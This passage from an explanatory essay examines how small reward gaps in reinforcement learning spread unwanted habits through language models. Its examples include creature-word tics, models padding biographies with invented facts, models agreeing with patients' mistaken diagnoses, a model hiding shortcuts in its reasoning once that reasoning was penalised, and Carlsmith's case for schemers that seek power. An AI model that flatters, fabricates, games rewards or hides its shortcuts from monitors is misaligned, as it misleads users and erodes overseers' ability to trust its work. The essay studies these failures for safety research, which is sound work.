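A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and the company found that most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful with language. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so on average Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

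The instructions explained part of this, and the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality explained more. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

That figure is the share of datasets in which answers that mentioned creatures scored higher, and it would be the same whether mentioning a goblin added 0.001 or half a point to the reward. If creatures had no effect on the reward, those answers would score higher in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but doesn't give their size. Mentioning creatures gained nothing or lost reward in the other quarter or so of the datasets, and the habit grew anyway.

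The habit also spread to settings where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature mentions rose under those instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. The growth formulas could explain this if both settings share the part of the network that makes creature words likely. An update would then add a similar amount to a creature word's logit in each setting, which multiplies the word's odds by a similar factor. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy instructions would come with a rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000 elsewhere.

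So a habit can spread beyond the episodes that reward it even when the divergence rate *f* is low. The rest of training might reduce the habit, but only if other graders penalize it, and a grader that checks whether code works won't take points off for a goblin in the explanation.

### How a habit passes to the next model

GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this partly to reusing model outputs as training data. Developers often collect answers from one model and train the next to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If reward has made a verbal habit more common in the first model, some of the collected answers will contain it, and the next model will start reinforcement learning with a higher rate of the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and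 gremlins. Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Suppose reinforcement learning triples the odds of a habit in each generation of models, and the habit starts in 1 answer out of 10,000. If each new model started afresh, each would finish at about 3 in 10,000. If each instead started where its predecessor finished, the rate would be about 3 in 10,000 after one generation, 9 after two, 27 after three and 81 after four. A reward gap too small to matter in one training run could therefore matter a good deal after several. Under the plain gradient, the habit would also grow faster in each generation, because it would be more common at the start. A small inherited share can be enough, as the 1.2% of cheating examples was in Khalifa and colleagues' number game.

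OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for the model to avoid creature words.

Filtering training data may not always stop a model from inheriting a habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that Google's Gemini acquires through fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. This suggests that a model can inherit a tendency from examples that don't visibly contain it. OpenAI's filter is more likely to work,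 because a particular word is much easier to find and delete than a mood.

In an earlier post, the same team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning, though the team warns against assuming the same of other models. If the finding does apply to other models, a finished model's habits may partly reflect what earned reward for an older one, and a developer who audits only the current graders could miss the cause.

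### What happens when one weight doubles

Outsiders can't calculate the reward gap in either of OpenAI's cases, but they can in two experiments from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with flawed rewards and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They also built a coding task, but the other two are closer to flattery because the flaw in each is a bias in the scoring.

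In one task, models wrote a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combined scores for detail, correctness, and quality. The detail score rose with the number of factual claims, up to 15. The correctness score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and an AI judge scored quality. The reward also included a small penalty for very simple prose. Some models trained with equal weights on the three scores, and others with the weight on detail doubled.

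| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Before training | After training, equal weights | After training, detail counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The models became more accurate when the weights were equal, but when detail counted double, they were filling their paragraphs with invented dates, places and awards within 200 training steps. Wong and colleagues point out that doubling the weight is a plausible choice, since models trained with equal weights write rather short biographies and a developer might well want more detail.

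The scores show roughly why the change had such a large effect. A model trained with equal weights makes five or six claims, and about half of them are right. One more invented claim would gain about 0.07 for detail but lose slightly more than that in correctness, so it would slightly lower the total reward. Doubling the weight on detail raises the gain to about 0.13, so the same claim would increase the total by about 0.06. The model can get this modest increase in nearly every episode, and can keep getting it as it adds more claims.

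Training with equal weights produced a model that writes accurate biographies, even though the other model's padded ones would score slightly more in total under those weights (1.46, against about 1.40). A likely reason is that the first extra invention or two would lower the reward and only further padding would raise it, so small steps from an accurate biography don't lead to a padded one. When detail counts double, the padded biographies score about 0.65 more than the accurate ones, and every step towards them raises the reward.

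Training can therefore fail to produce the signal-exploiting model even when that model has a higher average reward. This experiment doesn't show that a threshold lies between 0.06 and 0.65, though, because the outcome seems to have depended on how much reward each small change brought during training.

### Agreeing with a patient who is wrong

For the other task, medical advice, Wong and colleagues took patients' questions from a website where doctors reply and added a leading question to each. The added question suggested a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an incorrect one in the rest. For example, a patient who asks which everyday habits damage teeth might add that smoking surely strengthens the gums.

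A second AI model compared each answer with the real doctor's reply, and its verdicts matched human judgements on 96% of a sample of 50. An answer consistent with the doctor's earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer earned 0.5 if it agreed with the patient's mistaken suggestion and 0 otherwise. The researchers meant this to imitate a grader that mostly rewards correctness but also favours agreement with the patient.

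The reward for agreeing with a mistake was never higher than the reward for being right, but the models still learned to agree with mistakes. After 400 training steps of 256 answers each, answers that endorsed a patient's mistaken suggestion were 22 to 23 percentage points more common than in models trained without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues describe this as a suboptimal way to earn reward. That is true for a model that would answer correctly, but this model answered only about 25% of these questions correctly before training. If the patient is wrong and the model would answer correctly with probability *q*, giving its own answer earns *q* on average and agreeing earns 0.5, so agreeing earns more whenever *q* is below 0.5.

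The model often can't determine whether the patient is wrong, which makes agreement even more attractive. If agreeing with a correct suggestion counts as a correct answer, a model that always agrees earns 1 when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.75. Ignoring the suggestion earns more only on questions the model would get right more than 75% of the time.

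Part of that advantage is legitimate, because a model that pursues the goal of giving good advice should also take a sensible suggestion seriously. The exploit increases reward only when the patient is wrong, which is half of the episodes, so *f* is at most about 0.5. The gap *d* in those episodes is about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The average advantage is then roughly 0.125, which is large compared with what a slight preference for flattery would produce.

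A much smaller reward for agreement might have worked nearly as well. Wong and colleagues used GRPO with the usual division of rewards by their standard deviation, so when every attempt at a question is wrong and only some agree with the patient, a bonus of 0.05 would push the model towards agreement as strongly as one of 0.5. When some attempts are right, they score highest, so training favours them. The size of the bonus and the model's ability to learn the medicine matter more on these questions.

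In the number game, a modest cut in the reward for cheating was enough to suppress it, probably because those models could learn to solve the puzzles honestly. But a small model can't learn much medicine from being told only whether its answers match a doctor's, which is probably why agreement spread even though it earned half as much as a correct answer.

The models' manner also changed, though the reward didn't directly depend on it. They told patients more often that they were absolutely right, and they validated patients' worries before answering. Sometimes they presented the correct diagnosis as an unlikely alternative to the patient's own. Counting only wrong diagnoses would underestimate how much the training had changed the models.

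### A penalty that taught silence

A grader can also create a reward gap by taking points away. This happened by accident in a small training run at Google that didn't feed into any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, how often the model mentioned hacking stayed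 about the same.

The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, but these are percentages of the shortcuts, not of all its answers. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. On that rough estimate, most of the increase in unmentioned shortcuts came from additional shortcuts, not from old ones that the model stopped discussing.

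The relevant gap here is the difference in reward between taking a shortcut silently and taking the same shortcut while discussing it. Both versions pass the same tests, so even a tiny penalty on the discussion gives the silent version a higher reward. None of Google's percentages measures that gap, so they can't show how small it could have been. They do show that the penalty failed to make honest work the higher-reward option, since shortcuts became more common while it was in force.

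## How many episodes does frontier training provide, and how long are they?

Google's accidental penalty changed a model's habits in a small training run. Companies train their main models for much longer, so a habit has more time to spread and chance has less influence on the result. It is hard to say how much longer, because few companies publish the number of episodes, and most of the large figures from 2026 are counts of something other than episodes.

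### A large run with a full count

The clearest figures for a large run are almost two years old. They come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Training took 10,400 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions:

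10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million episodes

If the divergence rate *f* were 1%, about 53,000 of those episodes would have been divergent. R1-Zero's true rate may well have been lower, since there are few ways to cheat a grader that compares the final answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek's next model, R1, also trained on 66,000 general questions scored by reward models, where flattery or padding could raise the reward more often.

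In a run of this size, noise would hide only very small reward gaps. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of about 0.0002 equals the noise after 5.3 million episodes. If the gap exists only in a recognisable 1% of episodes, it must be about 0.002 in each of those to equal the noise. Both figures assume that the model shows the behaviour wherever it earns more reward. If the model shows it only a tenth of the time, the gap has to be about three times as large.

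The number of updates can limit a habit's growth more than noise does. In the earlier example, a habit starts in 10% of attempts and earns 0.005 extra reward. Under the replicator rule with a step size of 0.01, it needed about 44,000 updates to reach half of all attempts, and after 10,400 updates it would have reached only about 16%. The step size was made up, so the 16% is not a forecast for a real model. Adding attempts to each update reduces the noise, but it doesn't make the habit grow faster unless the developer also takes larger steps.

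The KL penalty, which compares the model with a reference version, can also loosen over a long run. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference, initially the starting model, with the latest version of the model being trained. A habit that the penalty had stopped from growing could then start growing again.

### What the 2026 reports count

Much of today's training teaches models to act as agents, which run commands and edit files over many turns. Each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can't damage anything else, and companies have begun to publish how many sandboxes they create.

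The largest total comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Codepointer's summary of Moonshot's technical report, training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes built from 1.5 million images (stored templates for an environment). That is almost ten times R1-Zero's episode count, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the sandbox total includes evaluation and perhaps the copies Moonshot makes for grading, and leaves out any training tasks that don't need a sandbox.

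Moonshot also divided the training among nine models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then merged them. An even split would give each model about 5.7 million sandboxes, close to the number of episodes in R1-Zero's training.

DeepSeek now works in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning, then teaching a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists and tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. An exploit that arises in one specialist can be reinforced only in that specialist's episodes, so the total across all specialists overstates how many episodes could reinforce it. But the final model can still learn the exploit by imitation, without earning reward for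 it.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of DeepSeek's sandbox system serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and that a single job may request up to 32,000. In two days, the unit serves more sandboxes than the total number of attempts R1-Zero made. Training shares the system with evaluation and data preparation, so the daily total is weak evidence of the size of any one run.

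Amazon's figures are easier to convert into episode counts. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 training runs for coding agents over two weeks in October 2026. They used 3.1 million sandboxes, or about 26,000 per run. Each episode normally needs one sandbox for the agent to work in and another for the tests, so the average run probably had about 13,000 episodes.

An *f* of 1% may be too low for those runs, because their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where Rajan's attackers found exploitable tests in 22% to 58% of a sample. Amazon's system now ignores changes to test configuration files, which an earlier agent had made to bypass the tests. The system's grading is also noisy, since 15 of 500 reference fixes passed or failed depending on conditions such as network access.

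Three research reports add smaller or partial counts. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in 2,200 automatically generated environments, with 1,024 attempts per step, and reports results from step 34. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a robot planner on 384 episodes per round and got its best version after six rounds. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes training a coding agent across about 120,000 environments.

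| Date of report | Training | Published figures | Episodes | Divergent episodes if *f* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1-Zero | 10,400 steps of 512 attempts | 5.3 million | 53,000 |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash, coding agent | About 120,000 environments | Unknown | Unknown |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, nine models | 51.2 million sandboxes, including evaluation | Unknown | Unknown |
| September 2026 | *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 34 steps of 1,024 attempts | 35,000 | 350 |
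| October 2026 | *AgenticRoboRL* | Six rounds of 384 episodes | 2,304 | 23 |
| October 2026 | Amazon, average of 122 runs | About 26,000 sandboxes | About 13,000 (estimate) | 130 |

Even a correct count of episodes can overstate how many provide a training signal. In *AgenticRoboRL*, for example, groups in which all six attempts earned the same reward provided none.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI don't publish comparable episode totals for their main models. Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand training records for Claude Mythos Preview gives only a minimum for that model. If Mythos Preview's training had as many episodes as R1-Zero's, the network exploit that succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes would have succeeded about 530 times.

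### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

Companies say a little more about computing power. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5. This training used more compute than had gone into pretraining the base model. Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true at frontier labs generally. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the large closed companies haven't published how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

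Other reports also indicate a shift toward reinforcement learning, but they don't give its share of training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the labs as focused on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

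Inferring the number of episodes from compute would be risky. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, and argues that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. Chip time is an even rougher guide. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% in pretraining, because models spend so much of reinforcement learning generating text. A company that split its chip time equally between the two would probably do much less computation in reinforcement learning.

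The largest public study of what extra compute achieves is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Its experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours, and its largest single run used 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve to the early part of training and found that it closely predicted the later results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the curve as

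*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting reward, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, a run with ten times *C*mid gets 91% of the possible gain, and one with a hundred times gets 99%.

So a long run can spend most of its compute on the last few percent. By then, honest attempts at familiar tasks may nearly always pass or nearly always fail, and Prime Intellect's secretly rewarded word spread faster under those conditions. The scaling study measured pass rates without checking for exploits, so a pass earned by an exploit would raise its curve as much as an honest one.

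### Fewer rewards for the same amount of text

Episodes have also become longer. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later 65,536. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the company's research agent averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored over 200 web addresses per task. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, the median episode had 31 turns, the average was about 60, and one in twenty had more than 211. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on episodes of up to a million tokens, though the typical episode may be far shorter.

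Suppose a developer can generate 100 billion tokens, each turn takes 2,000 tokens, and the model tries a certain exploit on one turn in 10,000. The noise column again uses a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Average episode | Turns | Episodes | Gap that equals the noise | Episodes that contain the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 5 | 10 million | 0.00016 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 tokens | 50 | 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
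| 1 million tokens | 500 | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 4.9% |

Making episodes a hundred times longer leaves a hundredth as many rewards, so the reward gap has to be ten times larger to stand out from chance. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) shows how episode length limits the number of rewards in a real run. The system ran 280 attempts at once, each for at most 30 minutes, and apparently took about 46 hours to reach step 48. That is enough time for only about 26,000 attempts if each used its full half hour.

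Long episodes also make it harder to work out which action earned the reward. *AgenticRoboRL* trained on 26,052 of the model's responses, but they came from only 2,304 episodes, so about 11 responses shared each outcome. Having more responses per episode gives training more text to reinforce without adding evidence about which habit earns reward.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that researches and writes long reports, argues that this can cause mistaken reinforcement, because an attempt may score well by accident or while doing something undesirable, and training then strengthens everything in it. The report recommends an algorithm with a second network, called a critic, that estimates the expected reward as the attempt goes on. A critic can help show where in an attempt the expected reward rose. But if it rose because the model found a loophole, the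 critic would help training reinforce the loophole too.

Poor credit assignment probably weakens the reinforcement of small habits more than that of decisive exploits. A flattering phrase has little effect on whether a 200-turn coding task passes, so its contribution is hard to detect among hundreds of other decisions. But a change that makes every test pass determines the whole reward, no matter how many turns came before it.

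### More chances within each episode

In the table above, the model tries the exploit about 5,000 times in every row, because the total number of turns is the same. When episodes are longer, there are fewer of them, so a larger share contains at least one try. That raises the starting rate *p0* from about 1 in 2,000 episodes to about 1 in 20.

Under the plain gradient, this increase roughly cancels the extra compute per episode, because the exploit takes over in about a hundredth as many episodes, each a hundred times longer. Under the replicator rule, a higher starting rate saves much less time, so longer episodes would slow the takeover for a given amount of compute.

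Those calculations treat every turn as an independent draw, but an agent's later turns depend on its earlier ones. A model that answers once has to guess what the grader accepts, while an agent with hundreds of turns can run the tests, read the error, look through the files and try something else. Even if only the final result earns reward, the agent may reach a loophole it would almost never have guessed in one attempt. Being able to build on earlier turns very likely matters more than the number of turns alone.

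Time limits can also widen the gap. *OpenThoughts-Agent* gave no reward to attempts that ran out of time, and Codepointer reports that Moonshot deducted a point when K3 exceeded its token budget. Suppose an honest solution takes 40 minutes, an exploit takes 10, and the limit is 30. The honest attempt earns nothing, so the exploit's advantage is the whole reward.

Interruptions can favour short attempts even when rewards are equal. *DeepSeek-V4* states that if a system restarts interrupted attempts from scratch, shorter ones are more likely to finish, so training shifts the model towards them. For example, if the risk of interruption is 10% per hour, a one-hour exploit finishes 90% of the time and a five-hour honest attempt 59% of the time. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token so that interrupted attempts can resume.

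Some systems also spread one episode across several agents. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a coordinating model divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel, and training updates only the coordinator. If a sub-agent exploits a loophole, the reward reinforces how the coordinator delegated the work, which encourages a habit of cheating much less directly than reinforcing the sub-agent's own actions would.

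### Long tasks are not the same as long episodes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

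Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, so they don't give the length of a training episode. A model might finish a 27-hour task in far less time, or take many more steps than a person would. Pass-or-fail rewards vary most when a model succeeds half the time, as it does on tasks at its 50% time horizon, so developers have good reason to include tasks near that horizon in training. As models improve, those tasks will tend to need longer episodes.

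*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. METR's November figure, a doubling about every 3.6 months, is still roughly tenfold a year. If episode length grew even a fraction as fast, longer episodes would use much of the extra compute. A twentyfold increase in compute with episodes ten times as long only doubles the number of episodes, which reduces the smallest gap distinguishable from chance by about 30%.

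### More episodes of the same kind, or more kinds?

Developers also add new tasks as they add episodes. K3 had 51.2 million sandboxes, or about 34 per image. Amazon's average run had far fewer sandboxes but only 24 to 88 images, so each image had about 300 to 1,100 sandboxes. A model may therefore practice an exploit that works in a single environment more often in one of Amazon's small runs than in all of K3's training.

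Suppose a run has 5 million episodes and one loophole that works in 1% of them. That gives 50,000 relevant episodes, and a gap of about 0.0022 in each would equal the noise. Suppose the developer then increases the run to 50 million episodes and *f* stays at 1%. If the new tasks contain the same loophole, there are 500,000 relevant episodes, and the gap that would equal the noise falls to about 0.0007. If each new batch of tasks has its own unrelated loophole, the original one still has only 50,000 relevant episodes, and the gap needed to equal the noise stays at about 0.0022.

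The original loophole could need a larger reward gap than before. If the developer reached 50 million episodes by making each batch ten times larger, the loophole appears in only 0.1% of each batch. Its average push on each update falls to a tenth of what it was, while the number of updates stays the same.

A general habit of working out what the grader rewards doesn't have this problem, though EleutherAI's experiments suggest that models differ a lot in how well they transfer exploits to new tasks. If a habit transfers to every environment, ten times as many episodes make the smallest reward gap distinguishable from chance about three times smaller, and a hundred times as many make it ten times smaller. For a trick that works in only one kind of environment, the much larger training runs of 2026 may have barely reduced this gap.

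## How large a reward gap can inductive biases offset?

A reward gap that is clearly distinguishable from chance can still leave the finished model's behaviour unchanged if an inductive bias favours the intended behaviour strongly enough. An inductive bias is a tendency that comes from something other than reward, such as the network's architecture, the optimiser, or what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

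### How much slack does training leave?

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares low-slack training to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high-slack training to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money sometimes. If a model earns less reward than it could, that is a strong reason to expect training not to produce it when slack is low, but a weak reason when slack is high.

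Slack is separate from how varied the training is. Carlsmith imagines rewarding a model for collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold objects. A model that wants anything gold earns as much as one that wants coins, so training can't favor either on the basis of reward, however little slack there is. Adding gold cupcakes to the training would raise the divergence rate *f*, whereas reducing slack makes training more sensitive to a given gap *d*.

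The case for high slack starts with analogies. Carlsmith mentions evolution, which left people free to have fewer children than they could, and the brain's reward system, which doesn't push many people very hard to get the far greater pleasure they could have. The case for low slack is that developers can probably reduce it by training for longer on more data, as they have been doing. Carlsmith guesses that pretraining currently has less slack than reinforcement learning, but he isn't sure how much either has, or that the concept will hold up.

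Carlsmith leans towards wanting less slack, meaning less room for the model to deviate from the top-scoring behaviour, because the result of training would be easier to predict. He calls it wishful thinking when people accept that graders will sometimes reward dishonesty but hope that the model turns out honest anyway, since slack allows deviation in any direction. Expecting honesty in particular requires a further reason, such as honesty being simpler or more natural.

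Carlsmith points out that a bias towards simplicity could work in two ways. A simpler goal might free up parameters that the network can use to score higher, in which case the reward gap already includes its advantage. Or the optimiser might favour simple goals even when they bring no extra reward. Only the second is a separate effect that a reward advantage has to offset.

### Does pressure to score well predict what a model learns?

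Turner doubts that anyone can predict the result of training by comparing how two kinds of model would score. Developers routinely stop training while the score is still improving. A small network can also score better after imitating a larger network's predictions than after training to the end on the original data, so ordinary training evidently misses better solutions that the small network could represent.

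Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replies that training obviously pushes models to score well, but not necessarily to think about scoring well. He would assume the level of performance future models will reach, then ask which kind of model the inductive biases make easiest to produce at that level. Turner answers that nobody has shown that training trades performance against bias in this way.

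Carlsmith's view is closer to Hubinger's. He imagines predicting which house someone will buy when the buyer is looking hard for the cheapest one but also has other, poorly understood criteria. He would base his prediction on price. That seems reasonable when the prices are far apart, but Turner's objection is a good one when they differ by a few pounds, and many of the reward gaps in question are small. To say more, we need to know how much reward a given amount of bias can offset. One common training method sets this explicitly.

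### Putting a number on the bias

The method is the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the starting one. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and the weight *β* (beta) sets the charge per unit. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − *β* × KL divergence

The best policy for this objective gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by *e*^(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as a generalised Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This makes the loose analogy in the behavioral selection model exact, at least for a model trained until it reaches the best policy.

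If the exploit earns *d* more than the intended behaviour on some prompt, then

final odds of exploiting = starting odds × *e*^(*d*/*β*)

The two behaviours end up equally common when

*d* = *β* × ln(starting odds in favour of the intended behaviour)

Suppose the coding assistant initially favours the honest repair over the line about 1900 by 10,000 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21, so the break-even gap is 0.46 with *β* = 0.05 and 0.009 with *β* = 0.001.

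| Starting odds for intended behaviour | Break-even gap, *β* = 0.05 | Break-even gap, *β* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| 1 million to 1 | 0.69 | 0.014 |

The exploit rate rises gradually as the reward gap passes the break-even point. With odds of 10,000 to 1 against the exploit and *β* = 0.05, the exploit appears in about 12% of attempts at a gap of 0.36 and about 88% at a gap of 0.56.

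The break-even gap depends much more on the penalty weight *β* than on the exploit's starting odds. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, raises the gap by half, while cutting *β* from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers it fiftyfold. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the related point that the penalty applies to answers that are unlikely under the reference model, so if the reference already takes a shortcut fairly often, training can narrow the model's behaviour to that shortcut with little penalty.

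The divergence rate *f* doesn't appear in the formula because a model that changes its behaviour only where there is a loophole incurs the penalty only there, whereas one that searches every task for loopholes incurs it on every task. Suppose searching starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and raises reward by 0.5 in 1% of episodes. Its average advantage is 0.005, below the break-even gap of 0.009 even at *β* = 0.001. A habit that appears only on the tasks with the loophole has a gap of 0.5 on those tasks, well above the break-even gap.

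### When the penalty offsets less than the formula suggests

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that real algorithms only approximate this objective. GRPO can differ from it substantially because it divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which replaces *d* with *d*/σ. If σ is 0.5, the break-even gaps in the table halve.

If only the exploit makes rewards differ, normalisation cancels out the size of the reward gap. Training then effectively maximises 2·arcsin(√*p*), where *p* is the exploit's probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives this function for this kind of normalisation. At *p* = 0.5, the function's slope is 2. The penalty's slope is 9.2*β*, where *β* is the penalty's weight, if the odds against the exploit started at 10,000 to 1. So in large groups, the exploit grows to more than half of all attempts at any weight below about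 0.2, however small the gap. A weight of 0.05 would slow this growth slightly.

Developers sometimes replace the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the penalty pulls the log-odds back in proportion to how far they have moved from the reference, so the pull returns to zero whenever a developer makes the current model the new reference. If the model has time to settle after each of ten such replacements, the odds multiply by *e*^(*d*/*β*) ten times, and the break-even gap at *β* = 0.05 falls from 0.46 to 0.046.

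With no penalty, *β* and the break-even gap are both zero, so any reward advantage wins eventually, and the intended behaviour survives only if training ends first. Under the replicator rule, *T* steps of size *η* multiply the exploit's odds relative to the intended behaviour by *e*^(*ηdT*), so 1/(*ηT*) takes the place of *β*. With an illustrative *η* of 0.01, a run of 10,000 steps acts like a penalty weight of 0.01, and initial odds of 10,000 to 1 against the exploit offset a gap of about 0.09. A run ten times as long offsets a tenth of that. Under the plain gradient, a run of the same length would offset a much larger gap, because rare exploits grow much more slowly.

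### Which weights do developers use?

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives 0.05 as the default penalty in open-instruct, a public set of training tools. But he also shows a run with the same tools that used no penalty over about a million episodes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used no penalty for training models to fix bugs, but used 0.001 for training them to write stories because its Llama models were unstable without a penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 on school mathematics.

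Several of the best-known open recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Skywork OR-1, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement. Kimi K3's report does not mention one. When Lambert and colleagues built TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. *DeepSeek-V4* says only that its settings stayed close to those of earlier models. The penalty weights used by the large closed companies are mostly unknown.

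Agent training often limits how far the model drifts from the slightly older copy that generates its attempts, because this drift can develop during long episodes and make training collapse. A penalty on this drift limits each update but doesn't keep the model near where it started. Some experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* use this kind of penalty with a weight of 0.04, so that weight shouldn't go into the break-even formula.

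Lambert agrees in *Q&A 3* of the same course that one reason to drop the KL penalty is that automatic checks are closer to the truth than a reward model, so they leave less to exploit. This reason is more convincing for mathematics answers than for code, where Rajan's audit found many tests that accept incorrect code.

Reinforcement learning has a mild conservative bias. Lambert describes research by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that training on a model's own attempts tends to reach a policy close to the original model, out of those that solve the new task. This bias should favor honest work when it earns the same reward as the exploit. It is much less reassuring when the exploit earns more, because the honest policy is then not among the top-scoring solutions.

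### Is the intended goal simpler?

The starting odds in these calculations describe behaviour, whereas some arguments about inductive bias concern which goals behind that behaviour are simplest for a network to have.

Carlsmith tries to put an upper limit on how much simplicity could matter. He is comparing schemers, which seek reward as a means to later power, with models that have other goals. Since many goals could motivate scheming, training could pick whichever is simplest. Carlsmith asks how many parameters this would save compared with a goal like honesty:

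1. A model like GPT-4 has something like a trillion parameters.
2. Suppose at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty.
3. Suppose the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts.
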